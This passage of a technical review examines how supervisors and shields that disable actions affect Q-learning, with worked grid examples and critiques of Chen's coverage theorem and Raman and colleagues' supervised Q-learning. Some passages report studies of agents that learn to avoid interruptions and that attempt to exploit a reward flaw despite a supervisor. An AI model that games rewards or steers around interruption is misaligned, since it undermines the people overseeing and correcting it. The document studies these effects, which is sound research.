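But the survey also includes shields, which are safety components computed from a model, and other methods that start from temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". The robot's rule is easy to write in this language: always, if the action is "right", the next action is not "right". Chen explains elsewhere in the same paper that these methods convert the formula into an automaton or a similar model. The automaton for this rule must store whether the last action was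 "right". A shield that uses it can block "right" in cell 1 on one visit and allow it on another, as Chen's supervisor does.

Memory is also standard in reactive synthesis, the branch of computer science that derives systems from temporal-logic specifications. Ehlers and colleagues describe its usual product as a transducer, a finite automaton whose output depends on its current state and therefore on what has happened before.

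Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe classical shields as memoryless, which seems to support Chen's view. Such a shield looks up the current state and blocks the actions that are unsafe there. However, this is a state of the model, which may be a product that already contains the specification automaton, so a shield that is memoryless on the product can still depend on the history of the environment. The paper's general definition makes a shield a function of the history.

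Chen's contrast therefore doesn't hold in general. Shields built from such automata, like Chen's supervisor, are dynamic with respect to environment states and static with respect to product states. Dependence on history was also part of the theory that Chen adapts. In Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, a supervisor is a function of the event string, and Lima notes in slides that its decision may change on later visits to the same state.

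Chen's other contrast with the earlier methods is more convincing. Those methods look for the best policy within the restrictions, while Chen asks when a restricted agent can still learn the unrestricted optimum. This difference in what the agent is supposed to learn holds regardless of who invented dynamic disablement.

### What the learner has to see

In Chen's loop, the behaviour policy receives the admissible set, but the agent's table of action values has entries only for environment states. The agent therefore can't tell from the cell alone why its choices in cell 1 vary.

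This hidden variation doesn't change what an action does. "Right" in cell 1 leads to cell 2 with the same reward whatever came before. If the agent uses the ordinary Q-learning update, which takes the maximum over all actions, including disabled ones, its table still estimates the values of the original task. Whether those estimates converge depends on which actions the supervisor lets the agent try.

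The problem arises when the agent needs to act well under the supervisor. "Right" might have the highest value in the table for a cell where it is currently disabled. The agent can take the second-best action instead, but all the values in the table are calculated as if nothing will be disabled later.

The agent can instead learn the values of the supervised task by taking the maximum only over the actions that will be enabled next. A table of cells and actions is still enough for the ban on two consecutive "right" moves, provided that the agent sees the admissible set. The next state of H depends only on the action the robot has just taken, so the cell and the action together determine what follows.

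This no longer works if the rule forbids three consecutive "right" moves. Suppose a robot in a corridor is two cells to the left of the goal. It loses one point per step and can run into a wall to break up a series of "right" moves. If its last action was not "right", it can reach the goal in two steps. If it has just moved right once, it needs three, because it has to interrupt the series. All four actions are enabled in both cases, so even the admissible set doesn't distinguish them. Without discounting, the correct value of "right" is −2 in the first case and −3 in the second. A table with one entry for that cell and action would mix the two values in proportions that depend on how the robot usually arrives.

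The general remedy is to show the agent the product state. The supervised task is then an ordinary Markov decision process in which each state has a fixed set of actions, so standard Q-learning applies. But this requires a larger table. For the original rule in Chen's grid, the agent would have to learn values for 26 non-goal product states instead of 15 cells. It would also learn the best behaviour under the rule, which is not what Chen wants to preserve.

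### When no action is left

An effective supervisor can leave the agent with nothing to do. Suppose designers give the robot two rules:

- After two consecutive "down" moves, the next action must be "right".
- The robot may move right only directly after moving up.

Each rule on its own always leaves at least one action available. Together, they leave the admissible set empty after "down, down", because the first rule permits only "right" and the second forbids it. Chen notes that the agent then deadlocks and the episode ends early unless it has already reached the goal.

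The existence result still holds, because the sequence "down, down" satisfies both rules. Effectiveness only means that the agent's possible sequences match the specification, and a specification can contain sequences that can't be continued. The supervisor can't get the robot unstuck either, because it can't choose an action.

Dead ends can also distort learning. Suppose the robot loses one point per step and the software treats a deadlock like any other end of an episode, with no further losses. Moving "down, down" into a deadlock loses two points, while reaching the goal loses at least six, so a robot that learns the values of the supervised task will learn to get stuck. Designers can avoid this with a large penalty for deadlock, but it is better to remove the dead ends before training.

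In Chen's setting, the admissible set is empty exactly when H is in a state with no outgoing transitions, so these cases are easy to find. A designer can delete those states from H, then any states that have lost their last transition, and so on. In the example, this forbids the second "down".

Without a model of the environment, however, the repair may forbid too much. For example, two "down" moves from cell 7 take the robot to the goal, where it needs no further action. Only someone who knows the grid can keep that route and remove the others.

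Checking for empty sets doesn't find every way the robot can get stuck. If the rule is "never move right", the robot always has three actions available, but it can only go up and down the left column. Ehlers and colleagues call this a livelock. Detecting it requires the full nonblocking check, which needs a model of the environment.

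## When a restricted agent can still learn the unrestricted optimum

If a supervisor disables an action every time the agent visits a certain state, the agent never tries that action there, and the action's table entry for that state never changes. This breaks Q-learning's requirement that the agent keep trying every action in every state. Other entries can also become wrong, because each update uses the maximum over all the entries of the next state, including any that are stuck at their initial values.

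*Safely Interruptible Agents* studies this problem in agents that a human operator can interrupt during training. If the operator always interrupts the agent in some situations, it may never learn the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong therefore give each interruption a chance of not taking effect. This chance shrinks towards zero slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often, so Q-learning learns the values of the uninterrupted task.

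This doesn't help if a rule must hold throughout training, because the agent would occasionally break it. Chen instead enforces the rule at every step and relies on the supervisor's memory to leave each action available on some visits to a state.

### The coverage condition

Let K be the specification and G the environment. K covers G if, for every non-goal state s and every action a, K contains a sequence l that leads from the initial state to s, and also contains la, which is l followed by a. The supervisor may disable a after every other sequence that leads to s.

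Chen's main theorem is that an effective supervisor is optimality-preserving if and only if K covers G. "Optimality-preserving" here means that every action in every non-goal state has a positive probability of occurring in an episode. This definition doesn't involve rewards or values. The convergence theorem for Q-learning connects it to the unrestricted optimum, because that theorem requires the agent to try each of these actions in each state infinitely often.

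To prove the theorem, suppose first that K covers G. Then every state s and action a have a suitable route l. The supervisor is effective, so it enables each action along l and then a. The behaviour policy gives every enabled action a positive probability, so the probability that the agent produces la is a product of finitely many positive numbers and is therefore positive. Conversely, suppose that a has a positive probability of occurring in s. Then the agent can produce some sequence l that leads to s and follow it with a. The supervisor must have enabled all these actions, so l and la are both in K.

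With four actions and ε = 0.1, each enabled action has a probability of at least 1/40. In each episode, the agent therefore has at least a 1 in 2.56 million chance of following a route of three actions and then taking the action in question. Because this lower bound is the same in every episode, the agent makes the visit infinitely often with probability 1 over infinitely many episodes.

This last step fails if exploration fades too quickly. Suppose the chance of trying a particular non-greedy action on the nth visit to a state is 1/n. Without a supervisor, the agent still tries that action infinitely often, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Under a supervisor, it may need two exploratory moves in a row, one to make the action available and one to take it. The chance of both is about 1/n², and these chances have a finite sum, so the agent may do both only finitely many times.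 In a similar calculation by Orseau and Armstrong, one schedule has the exploration rate and the chance that an interruption fails each shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so their product shrinks only as 1/n.

Coverage also doesn't guarantee that episodes end. Under the rule "never move right again after moving left", the robot on Chen's grid can reach every cell by moving only right and down. All four actions are available after any such route, so the rule covers the grid. But after its first "left", the robot can no longer reach the goal, so the episode never ends and the robot never tries "right" again. Chen discusses deadlock but not livelocks like this one. A time limit solves the problem if it is long enough for at least one permitted route to each state-action pair.

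A smaller gap is that the definition of coverage can include a route the agent can't complete, because the environment automaton in Chen's model has transitions out of goal states even though episodes stop there. Suppose there are only two cells, a start and a goal to its right, and the rule is that the first action must be "right". The sequence "right, left, left" is in K, so the pair of start cell and "left" counts as covered, but every episode ends after the first move. Designers can avoid this by removing the goal's outgoing transitions before they check for coverage.

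### Checking a rule before training

Like the test for a static mask, the check uses the product of G and the specification automaton H. For each non-goal state s, the designer lists the actions enabled in each reachable pair (q, s), where q is a state of H. If the lists together contain every action, Chen calls s visitable. If every non-goal state is visitable, K covers G.

Chen states the result only in this direction, but the converse is also true, so failing the check shows that K does not cover G. Suppose K covers G, and take any non-goal state s and action a. Then K contains a sequence l that leads to s, and it also contains la. Since H generates K, l takes H to a state q that has a transition for a. In the product, l leads to the pair (q, s), so that pair is reachable. The action a is possible there because G allows every action in every state. So a is on one of the lists for s. The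 same argument works for every action, so s is visitable.

Coverage and visitability are therefore equivalent. A failed check proves that the supervisor does not preserve optimality and identifies the missing pairs. Chen relies on the converse without stating it when concluding that a rule doesn't cover the grid because one cell isn't visitable.

### Two rules on the same grid

Chen's grid has 15 non-goal cells and four actions, which makes 60 cell-action pairs. Under the rule against two consecutive "right" moves, the only doubtful pairs are the 11 that combine "right" with a cell the robot can enter by moving right.

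In cell 1, the supervisor disables "right" if the robot has just moved right from cell 0, but permits it after "right, up" or "down, right, up". A similar route exists for all 11 pairs. The robot can travel along the top row by alternating "right" and "up", then go down the column it needs. Its last move is then "up" or "down", so "right" is available and the rule covers the grid.

Chen's second rule allows "right" only directly after "down". No "down" move ends in the top row, so the supervisor never enables "right" in cells 0 to 3. In the other three rows, the robot can enter every cell from above and then move right. The rule therefore leaves out four state-action pairs and doesn't fully cover the grid.

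A third rule, which Chen uses in the paper's introduction, allows "right" only directly after two consecutive "up" moves. Two such moves can't end in either of the bottom two rows.

| Rule | Covered pairs | Missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No "right" directly after "right" | 60 of 60 | none |
| "Right" only directly after "down" | 56 of 60 | "right" in cells 0–3 |
| "Right" only directly after two "up" moves | 53 of 60 | "right" in cells 8–14 |

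### What a missing pair costs

Suppose the robot loses one point per step, with no discounting. The shortest route from cell 0 to the goal in cell 15 takes six moves. The second rule allows the robot to alternate "down" and "right" three times, which also takes six moves. So the best possible return, −6, is still available even though the rule doesn't cover the grid.

Whether the robot learns this depends on the starting values in its table. If every entry starts at zero, the four missing entries stay at zero, which is higher than any true value. The updates then treat every cell in the top row as worth zero. In cell 0, "up" gets a value of −1 and "down" a value of −2, so a robot that follows its table under the supervisor runs into the top border forever. Without the supervisor, it moves right until it reaches cell 3 and then runs into the right-hand border forever.

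If the entries start at −100 instead, the missing ones never determine the maximum. "Down" is an optimal move in every cell of the top row, so the other 56 entries still converge to the unrestricted optimum. A designer who has done the check can also exclude the four missing entries from the maximum.

Low starting values can't correct every learned value. Under the third rule, a robot in cell 14 never gets to try the step right into the goal. The best route it can learn from there is "up, up, right, down, down", so the table gives the cell a value of −5 instead of −1. The value for cell 0 is still correct, because the route along the top row and down the last column uses none of the missing pairs. A missing pair lowers a state's learned value only if every best route from that state needs the pair, and this may not be true of the initial state.

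Research on learning from incomplete data supports the idea that good returns don't require full coverage. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning*, point out that the usual guarantees fail as soon as the behaviour policy rules out a few clearly poor actions. They subtract a penalty from each update so that the algorithm avoids actions it has little data on. The penalty shrinks as the agent gathers more experience of a state-action pair. The algorithm can then find a nearly optimal policy from data that cover the pairs an optimal policy would use. They assume a discounted task and a fixed behaviour policy, so the result doesn't transfer directly to Chen's setting. But it suggests that full coverage matters mainly for getting every value in the table right.

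### Learning the optimum without obeying the rule

Even when coverage holds and every value is correct, an agent that must still obey the rule may choose poorly if it relies on those values. One example is a small task with two actions, R and d, and a rule against taking R twice in a row. The last column gives the unrestricted optimum, again without discounting.

| State | Action | Leads to | Reward | Optimal value |
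|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | R | Near | −1 | −2 |
| Start | d | Side | −1.5 | −3 |
| Near | R | Goal | −1 | −1 |
| Near | d | Near | −5 | −6 |
| Side | R | Goal | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Side | d | Side | −5 | −6.5 |

The only doubtful pair is R in Near, and the supervisor permits it after "R, d", so the rule covers all six pairs. An agent that explores under the supervisor therefore learns the values in the last column.

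An agent that acts on these values prefers R in Start, at −2, to the detour through Side, at −3. If the supervisor is still running, it disables R in Near, so the agent has to take d, which loses five points and leaves it in Near, before it can take R again. Its total is −1 − 5 − 1 = −7, compared with −3 for the detour. If someone removes the supervisor after training, the agent takes R twice and gets −2, but breaks the rule.

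The agent has learned exactly what Chen's theorem guarantees, but there is no limit to how many points it can lose as a result. If the penalty for staying in Near is 500 points instead of 5, the supervised agent ends up with −502, while the detour still loses only 3.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which combines Q-learning with a shield, also has the agent take the best action still enabled when its preferred action is disabled. This works well if the values already reflect the restriction, as they can when the agent learns values for product states.

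A milder version of the problem occurs on Chen's own grid. Under the rule against two consecutive "right" moves, "down" and "right" have equal values in most cells. A robot that always breaks these ties by choosing "down" reaches the bottom row after three moves. It then has to run into the border after each "right" before it can move right again, so it needs eight moves instead of six.

### Which optimum is worth learning

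The unrestricted optimum is the better target when the restriction isn't part of the job. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from these rewards will stay indoors. Its owners would rather it disregarded the interruptions when estimating rewards and learned that outdoor work is worth more.

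Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that Q-learning converges to the optimum of the unmodified task however the agent's actions are changed before they take effect, provided that it learns from the actions actually taken and visits every state-action pair infinitely often. They warn that epsilon-greedy exploration may not produce those visits. When the modification is a rule about past actions, Chen's theorem determines in advance whether the visits are still possible.

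They also ran an experiment in which an agent could do a task honestly for 2 points or exploit a flaw in the reward for 3. A supervisor tested the agent's policy in a simulation and, if the agent cheated there, made it abort the real task, with a penalty of 3 points. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning produced an agent that chose the real task and tried to cheat. The supervisor kept stopping it, so it earned little, as in the detour example. The experiment isn't a test of Chen's method, because this supervisor overrides actions and judges the agent's whole policy, but the agent fails for the same reason.

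In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) aim for the best policy that never violates safety, rather than the unrestricted optimum. Their safety filter replaces an action only if the action would take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent learns what happens when it proposes an action, including any replacement. They prove that an agent that learns an optimal policy in this environment, and keeps the same filter afterwards, earns as much reward as the best safe policy.

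In one set of experiments, a simulated car had to follow a circle or drive to a goal without hitting walls or pillars. With a filter that simulated the consequences of each action in advance, the car had no violations in five training runs per task, and its final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered baselines.

The filter depends only on the current state, so designers would need the product state to handle a rule about past actions. The agent in the detour example could then learn that starting with R leads to −7 and starting with d leads to −3.

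A designer can sometimes restrict an agent after training with almost no loss of return. *Follow the STARs* (2025) gives conditions under which a shield applied to a learned policy lowers its discounted return by at most a chosen amount, however small. Among other things, the agent must be able to satisfy the specification from every state, and the shield must change the agent's early behaviour very little. A shield that bans taking R twice would have to change that early behaviour, since the agent would otherwise break the ban on its second move.

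### How long the visits take

Coverage only separates pairs that the agent can never try from pairs that it can. Suppose a robot starts at the left end of a corridor, where "up", "down" and "left" all leave it where it is. The rule is that it may move right only directly after k consecutive "up" moves. This rule covers the corridor for every k. A robot that picks at random among its three available actions needs the following number of steps, on average, before it may move right for the first time:

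| k | Average number of steps |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 363 |
| 10 | 88,572 |

The specification automaton for k = 10 has only 11 states, so even a small automaton can make learning very slow. The robot also has to meet the same condition again before its next "right", and Q-learning needs many visits to each state-action pair if the rewards or transitions are random.

Convergence theorems don't reveal such delays. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (the first author is a different Chen), observe that results about what happens in the limit offer little guidance on how much data an algorithm needs. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, give a more useful estimate. Let μ be the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on its rarest pair. To bring every entry within a distance η of its optimal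 value, Q-learning needs at most about

1 / (μ(1 − γ)⁵η²) + T / (μ(1 − γ))

steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. T is the mixing time, which measures how long the agent's starting point continues to influence where it is. Both terms contain 1/μ, so if T stays the same, a pair that comes up half as often doubles the bound. Yan and colleagues cite a later analysis that reduces the fifth power to a fourth, and they describe that bound as tight in general for ordinary Q-learning. These results also assume a discounted task and a fixed behaviour policy, so they are only a rough guide to a supervised agent that learns in episodes.

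A restriction can also speed up learning. In the circle task of Oh and colleagues, the car learned substantially faster with the simulation-based filter than without it, probably because it wasted less experience driving into walls. The advantage was smaller in the other task, where the direct route was often safe. In general, the effect on learning speed probably depends on whether the restriction removes useless attempts or makes useful ones rare.

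### Where the theorem applies

Chen names two main limits. The environment must be deterministic and known, because the coverage check requires the product of H and G. Compliance must also be complete, meaning that the supervisor can disable any action and the agent never takes a disabled one.

Learning can still be useful despite the first limit, partly because the check uses only the environment's transitions, which may not be enough to calculate the best values directly. For example, designers may have a map of a building without knowing how long each corridor takes or how much each delivery is worth, and the agent can learn those from experience.

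Chen proposes using the theorem in a teacher-student setting, where a teacher with a full model restricts what a student may try. The teacher can check in advance whether the restrictions still let the student learn the unrestricted optimum. Chen suggests a curriculum that begins with deterministic tasks and adds randomness later. The theorem suits this setting because the student will eventually act without the teacher and will then need the unrestricted values. It is less useful for Chen's robot with the faulty motor drive, which needs the best route without consecutive right turns unless someone repairs the motor after training.

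Determinism looks like the easier assumption to relax. In a random environment, one could count a pair as covered if its action is enabled in some product state that the agent has a positive chance of reaching. The proof would then work much as before, and designers would need to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Chen suggests using probabilistic automata for this purpose but doesn't work out the details. If the environment is unknown, designers can still use a log of the agent's training to confirm coverage pair by pair, since any pair the agent has tried is covered. A pair it has never tried might be impossible or just rare.

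Chen's paper contains no learning experiment. It analyses the grids by inspecting their automata, so it gives no evidence of how many episodes a supervised robot needs or what return it achieves. No later paper seems to have extended the theorem.

Some practical work similarly separates choosing actions from learning values. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) trains a flight controller with a table of action values. Hard safety limits apply both when the agent chooses an action and when it updates the table. A further restriction applies only to the choice of action. It favours commands close to the previous one so that the controls don't jump back and forth. Like the robot's rule, this restriction depends on what the agent did last, and it affects which entries the agent updates but not the target values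 for those updates.

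## Learning when some events cannot be disabled

Chen's theorem assumes that the supervisor can disable every action, and Chen names uncontrollable actions as the next extension. A supervisor cannot, for example, stop a motor from failing or a part from slipping from a robot's gripper. Raman and colleagues had included such events a year earlier. Their agent learns under supervision, as Chen's does, but it looks for the best policy that obeys the rule rather than the unrestricted optimum. They call their paper the first to connect supervisory control with reinforcement learning, although Yamasaki and Ushio (2003) had already used learning to derive a supervisor in *Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems based on a Reinforcement Learning*.

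### Why a fault does not reduce to a probability

A Markov decision process normally has no uncontrollable actions. If a robot breaks down in 1% of its attempts to pick up a part, the action "pick up" has a 1% probability of leading to a state in which the robot is broken. This works when the aim is to optimise an expected total, because the agent needs only the average over the possible outcomes.

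A safety rule applies to every sequence of events that can occur, however rare. Suppose a shortcut saves the robot one point but leads to a violation 1% of the time, and the designers subtract 50 points for each violation. The shortcut still gains half a point on average, so the best policy takes it and sometimes breaks the rule. A larger penalty would deter the agent, but the designers would have to know the probability of a violation to set it correctly.

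Including the fault in the probabilities also removes it from the string of events. The string contains "pick up" whether or not the robot broke down, so an automaton that reads the string can't enforce a rule about what must happen after a breakdown. Raman and colleagues therefore keep faults and repairs as separate actions that the supervisor must always leave enabled.

If the next state records which fault has occurred, the automaton can read the fault from that state. The supervisor then needs only a list of the possible faults, and the learner can still use their probabilities to average over them.

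### Two robots and a buffer

Raman and colleagues illustrate the problem with two robots and a buffer that holds one part. Robot R1 carries parts from a pick-up point to the buffer, and R2 carries them from the buffer to a processing station. Each robot has six controllable actions: four moves, "pick up" and "drop". R2 can also break down and return to work after a repair, and both of these events are uncontrollable. There are three rules:

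1. R1 delivers to the buffer only when it is empty.
2. R2 takes a part from the buffer only when it is full.
3. Each robot delivers a part within five steps of picking it up.

Suppose the buffer is full, R2 is about to empty it, and R1 picks up its next part. This breaks no rule. But if R2 now breaks down, R1 can't deliver without breaking rule 1, and it will break rule 3 unless somebody repairs R2 in time. The specification therefore fails the controllability test, at least if steps pass whether or not the robots move. (If they didn't, the supervisor could hold R1 still until the repair.)

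Designers can test before training whether a supervisor can enforce the specification. If it can't, the most it can enforce is the largest controllable part of the specification. Raman and colleagues say this would involve R1 picking up a part only when the buffer is empty, though they don't work through the computation.

The full computation would probably forbid much more. R2 can also break down while carrying a part, and it may then miss the five-step limit whatever R1 does. If a broken robot can't deliver, the only way to guarantee rule 3 is to stop R2 from ever picking up a part. R1 then delivers one part, the buffer stays full, and production ends. A designer would presumably rewrite the rule, for example by pausing R2's five-step count during a breakdown. R2 could then work normally, and the restriction on R1 would remain.

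### From safe sequences to a supervisor

The paper's main example has only one robot, which has to collect items 1, 2 and 3 in that order and bring them back to its starting point. When it carries all three, it may accidentally drop item 1, which is an uncontrollable event. It must then immediately drop items 2 and 3 and pick up items 1, 2 and 3 again, with no other action in between.

Designers can write this rule as an automaton of safe sequences, with one state for normal operation and five for the stages of the recovery. Raman and colleagues turn such an automaton into a supervisor as follows:

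1. Add a violation state.
2. Keep all the existing transitions.
3. Wherever a state has no transition for some action, add one that leads to the violation state.
4. Make every action in the violation state lead back to it.

The supervisor disables each controllable action that would lead to the violation state. The admissible sets are the same as with Chen's automaton H, where a forbidden action has no transition. The violation state makes it easy to see where an uncontrollable action would break the rule. If one would, Raman and colleagues conclude that the specification is not controllable.

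That conclusion can be a false alarm. During the recovery, the automaton permits only the next step, so the construction sends a second accidental drop to the violation state. But this drop can't happen, because the robot doesn't carry all three items again until the recovery is over. The controllability theorem considers only strings that the plant can generate, so designers have to look for violations in the product of the automaton and the environment.

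The product requires a model of the environment, or at least of where faults can occur, and a learning agent often starts without one. Liu and colleagues study when data can replace the model. In their setting, designers have some event strings that the plant has produced and some that they know it cannot produce, and they need a supervisor that works for every plant consistent with both.

This requirement is hard to meet. Suppose designers have seen their robot reach the goal by the route bcf and want to guarantee that it stays on this route. The uncontrollable disturbance d didn't occur on that trip, but this doesn't show that it can't, so they would need separate grounds for ruling it out at each point along the route.

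### From unsafe sequences to a supervisor

It is sometimes easier to list what the robot must not do. In the pick-up task, for example, the robot must not make a U-turn, defined as two left turns or two right turns in a row (ll or rr). For such rules, Raman and colleagues start with an automaton that reaches a marked state when an unsafe sequence has occurred. They keep its existing transitions, and wherever a state has no transition for an action, they add one back to the initial state. The supervisor disables each controllable action that leads to a marked state.

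This can go wrong if the original automaton recognises only the bare patterns ll and rr. It then has four states: Start, Left (after one left turn), Right (after one right turn) and Unsafe. In Left, it has a transition for l but none for r, so the construction sends r back to Start. The right turn has now been forgotten, although it could be the first half of a U-turn. The sequence lrr shows the difference:

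| Action | State with bare patterns | State with overlaps included |
|---|---|---|
| l | Left | Left |
| r | Start | Right |
| r | Right | Unsafe, so the supervisor disables r |

The automaton in the last column has two more transitions, from Left to Right on r and from Right to Left on l. With the bare patterns, the supervisor permits the U-turn.

The paper's own automaton apparently includes these transitions, since Raman and colleagues list lrr and rlrll among the sequences it treats as unsafe, and the bare version would miss both. Their diagram's caption also gives lrfbrr, where f and b are moves forwards and backwards, but both versions detect that one. The general instructions don't mention overlaps, so a designer who supplies only the forbidden patterns could get a supervisor that doesn't enforce the rule. Lima's recipe from the earlier section avoids this error because it always keeps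 the longest ending of the sequence that could be the beginning of a forbidden pattern.

Sending unmatched actions to the initial state is safe for Chen's rule against two consecutive right turns. Only a right turn can begin that pattern, and a right turn is never unmatched because it either begins the pattern or completes it.

The designer also has to account for actions that are irrelevant to a rule. Picking up an item shouldn't erase the memory of the last turn, so Raman and colleagues tell the designer to add transitions that leave the state unchanged when the robot picks up or drops something. Without these transitions, the robot could turn left, pick up an item and turn left again.

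Even the correct automaton lets the robot reverse direction in its own lane without making two consecutive right turns. In this task, a turn also moves the robot one cell in its new direction. Suppose the robot is at (0, 0), facing up. A right turn takes it to (1, 0), facing right. A move backwards returns it to (0, 0), still facing right, and a second right turn takes it to (0, −1), facing down. If this is the quickest way home, a learner has an incentive to use it.

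### Reward machines

The order in which the robot collects the items is a rule about states, so the method uses a reward machine for it. A reward machine is an automaton that tracks an agent's progress and determines its reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. Each has a finite set of states U, an initial state, a function that gives the next state when certain events occur in the environment, and a function that gives the reward.

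In one example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state where reaching the office earns nothing. When the agent gets the coffee, the machine moves to a state where reaching the office earns a reward of 1. If the agent steps on a decoration, the machine moves to a state from which no more reward is possible.

The reward for entering the office therefore depends on history, which an ordinary Markov decision process doesn't allow. But it depends on history only through the current machine state. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, note that one can treat pairs of environment state and machine state as the states of an ordinary Markov decision process in which every policy earns the same expected return as in the original task.

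Raman and colleagues use the following rewards:

| Progress | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| No item collected | −10 |
| Item 1 collected | −8 |
| Items 1 and 2 collected in order | −6 |
| All three collected in order | −1 |
| Items collected in the wrong order | −20 |

A reward machine changes the reward for an action but never disables the action. The robot can therefore collect the items in the wrong order during training, and it learns from the low reward not to do so. A supervisor enforces only the rules about action sequences, and it does so from the first episode.

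### Supervised Q-learning

The agent learns a separate table of action values for each combination of a state of the safe-sequence automaton, a state of the unsafe-sequence automaton and a state of the reward machine. The pick-up task has six states for the recovery rule, three for the U-turn rule and five for the rewards, which makes 90 tables, not counting the states for violations and the end of the task. Many of these combinations never occur. For example, the robot can't be recovering from a dropped item before it has collected one.

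Let x be the current combination and Q_x its table. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It finds the actions that don't lead to a violation in either automaton.
2. It chooses among these by epsilon-greedy exploration, using the values in Q_x.
3. The environment carries out the action a and moves from s to s′.
4. The reward machine moves to its next state and gives the reward r.
5. Both automata move to their next states, which gives a new combination x′.
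6. The algorithm updates one entry of the table Q_x.

The update is

Q_x(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q_x(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q_x′(s′, b)],

where the maximum is over the actions b that the supervisor enables in x′. The formula in the paper by Raman and colleagues doesn't show this restriction on b, but the accompanying text requires it. It matters here because all the rewards in the table above are negative, so a disabled action's entry that stayed at zero would distort the maximum.

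Using x′ directs the agent towards the best rule-abiding policy. Suppose a left turn would take the robot to a corner where it needs to turn left again. The table for "last action was a left turn" contains the value of the detour the rule requires, and the update passes this value back to the first turn. The agent can then choose a different approach to the corner. Under Chen's scheme, the update would assume that the second left turn was available.

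Raman and colleagues don't prove that their algorithm converges, but the standard convergence argument for Q-learning on product states applies if the specification is controllable and has no dead ends, and the agent keeps trying every enabled action in every product state. Under these conditions, no policy that obeys the specification can do better by remembering more of the history than the product state records.

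Toro Icarte and colleagues prove convergence for a related algorithm that learns faster from the same experience. After each step, the algorithm computes the reward and next machine state that would have followed from every state of the reward machine, and updates the table for each one. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* does the same for a newer type of machine, and again derives convergence from the product process. Raman and colleagues update only the current table, though they could have updated the others too, since a left turn moves the robot to the same cell whatever it did before.

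The published pseudocode also has two gaps. One is in the update at the end of an episode, which adds αr to the old value without subtracting α times that value. If the last step has a reward of −1 and α is 0.1, the value falls by 0.1 on each visit and never converges. The update that Toro Icarte and colleagues use correctly moves the value towards r, so this is probably a misprint.

The pseudocode also has no step at which an uncontrollable event occurs. If the accidental drop is one of the agent's actions, the agent chooses whether to have an accident and will learn not to. The environment should generate the drop instead, and the automata must process it before the agent chooses again. The update can then average over accidents in the usual way, while the supervisor accounts for every possible accident.

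### The pick-up experiment

Raman and colleagues trained the robot for 500,000 episodes of at most 60 steps each, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The exploration rate started at 0.25 and fell by 5% every 10,000 episodes, to end at 0.019. By the end of training, the robot completed the task in about 95% of episodes. With exploration switched off, it completed the task optimally every time, which suggests random actions caused most of the remaining failures.

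The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The robot always starts from the same place, and without exploration it always makes the same choice in the same product state. Unless items fall at random, every test episode is identical, so a score of 100% amounts to one successful run. The paper doesn't report whether or how often item 1 fell.

The meaning of "optimally" is also unclear. The stated aim is to finish in as few steps as possible, but the rewards penalize early steps more than later ones. Ignoring discounting, reaching item 1 one step sooner adds ten points to the total, so the best policy would take up to nine extra steps on the way home to achieve it. Discounting strengthens this effect because later steps count for less. The paper doesn't compare the learned route with the shortest permitted one.

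The experiment shows that Q-learning can solve one small task under these restrictions, but it doesn't show what the supervisor contributed. Raman and colleagues don't compare their agent with one that receives a penalty for U-turns, which would have helped show how many violations the supervisor prevents and whether it slows learning. They also don't test an agent that has a supervisor but only a single table, which would have helped show whether the extra tables are worthwhile. They don't report results from repeated training runs, and they never simulate the two robots, whose specification fails the controllability test.

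### Looking more than one step ahead

The supervisor in this method disables an action only if that action would itself complete a violation. This is enough if the specification is controllable. Otherwise, an uncontrollable event may complete the violation, and the supervisor can prevent it only by disabling an earlier action. For example, the robot may move to a place from which a disturbance can carry it into the danger zone. That move violates nothing, so a supervisor that checks only the next transition permits it.

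Dead ends cause a similar problem, because an agent that avoids every immediate violation can still get stuck. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their marked states represent violations, whereas marked states in supervisory control usually represent completed tasks. Their algorithm therefore doesn't check for blocking, and they acknowledge that a method that handles both uses would need some changes.

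When a model is available, the deletion loop described earlier solves both problems before training, and the supervisor then needs to check only the next transition.

Without a model, an agent can try to learn which actions lead to trouble later. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses product states in this way. Each state has a safety score that is positive while the agent obeys the rule and negative when the agent breaks it. For each action, the agent learns the expected value of the lowest score it will receive from then on, and chooses the most rewarding action for which this value is above zero. The tasks used to test the method included moving a robot arm inside a cabinet.

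Such an agent can avoid an action that leads to a violation several steps later, but it has to learn these values first, so it has no guarantee during training. An action's expected value can also be high even if the action occasionally leads to a violation. If an action leads to a lowest score of 1 in 99% of cases and −1 in the rest, its expected value is 0.98, and the agent may take it, whereas a supervisor that has to rule out every violation would disable it.

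The deletion loop could also help with Chen's proposed extension. If some events are uncontrollable, designers could compute the largest controllable part of the specification and check whether it covers the environment. They wouldn't need to check any smaller part, because a language that contains a covering language also covers the environment. So if the largest controllable part leaves out some state-action pair, no supervisor that enforces the specification can let the agent try it.

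## Removing, refusing or replacing an action

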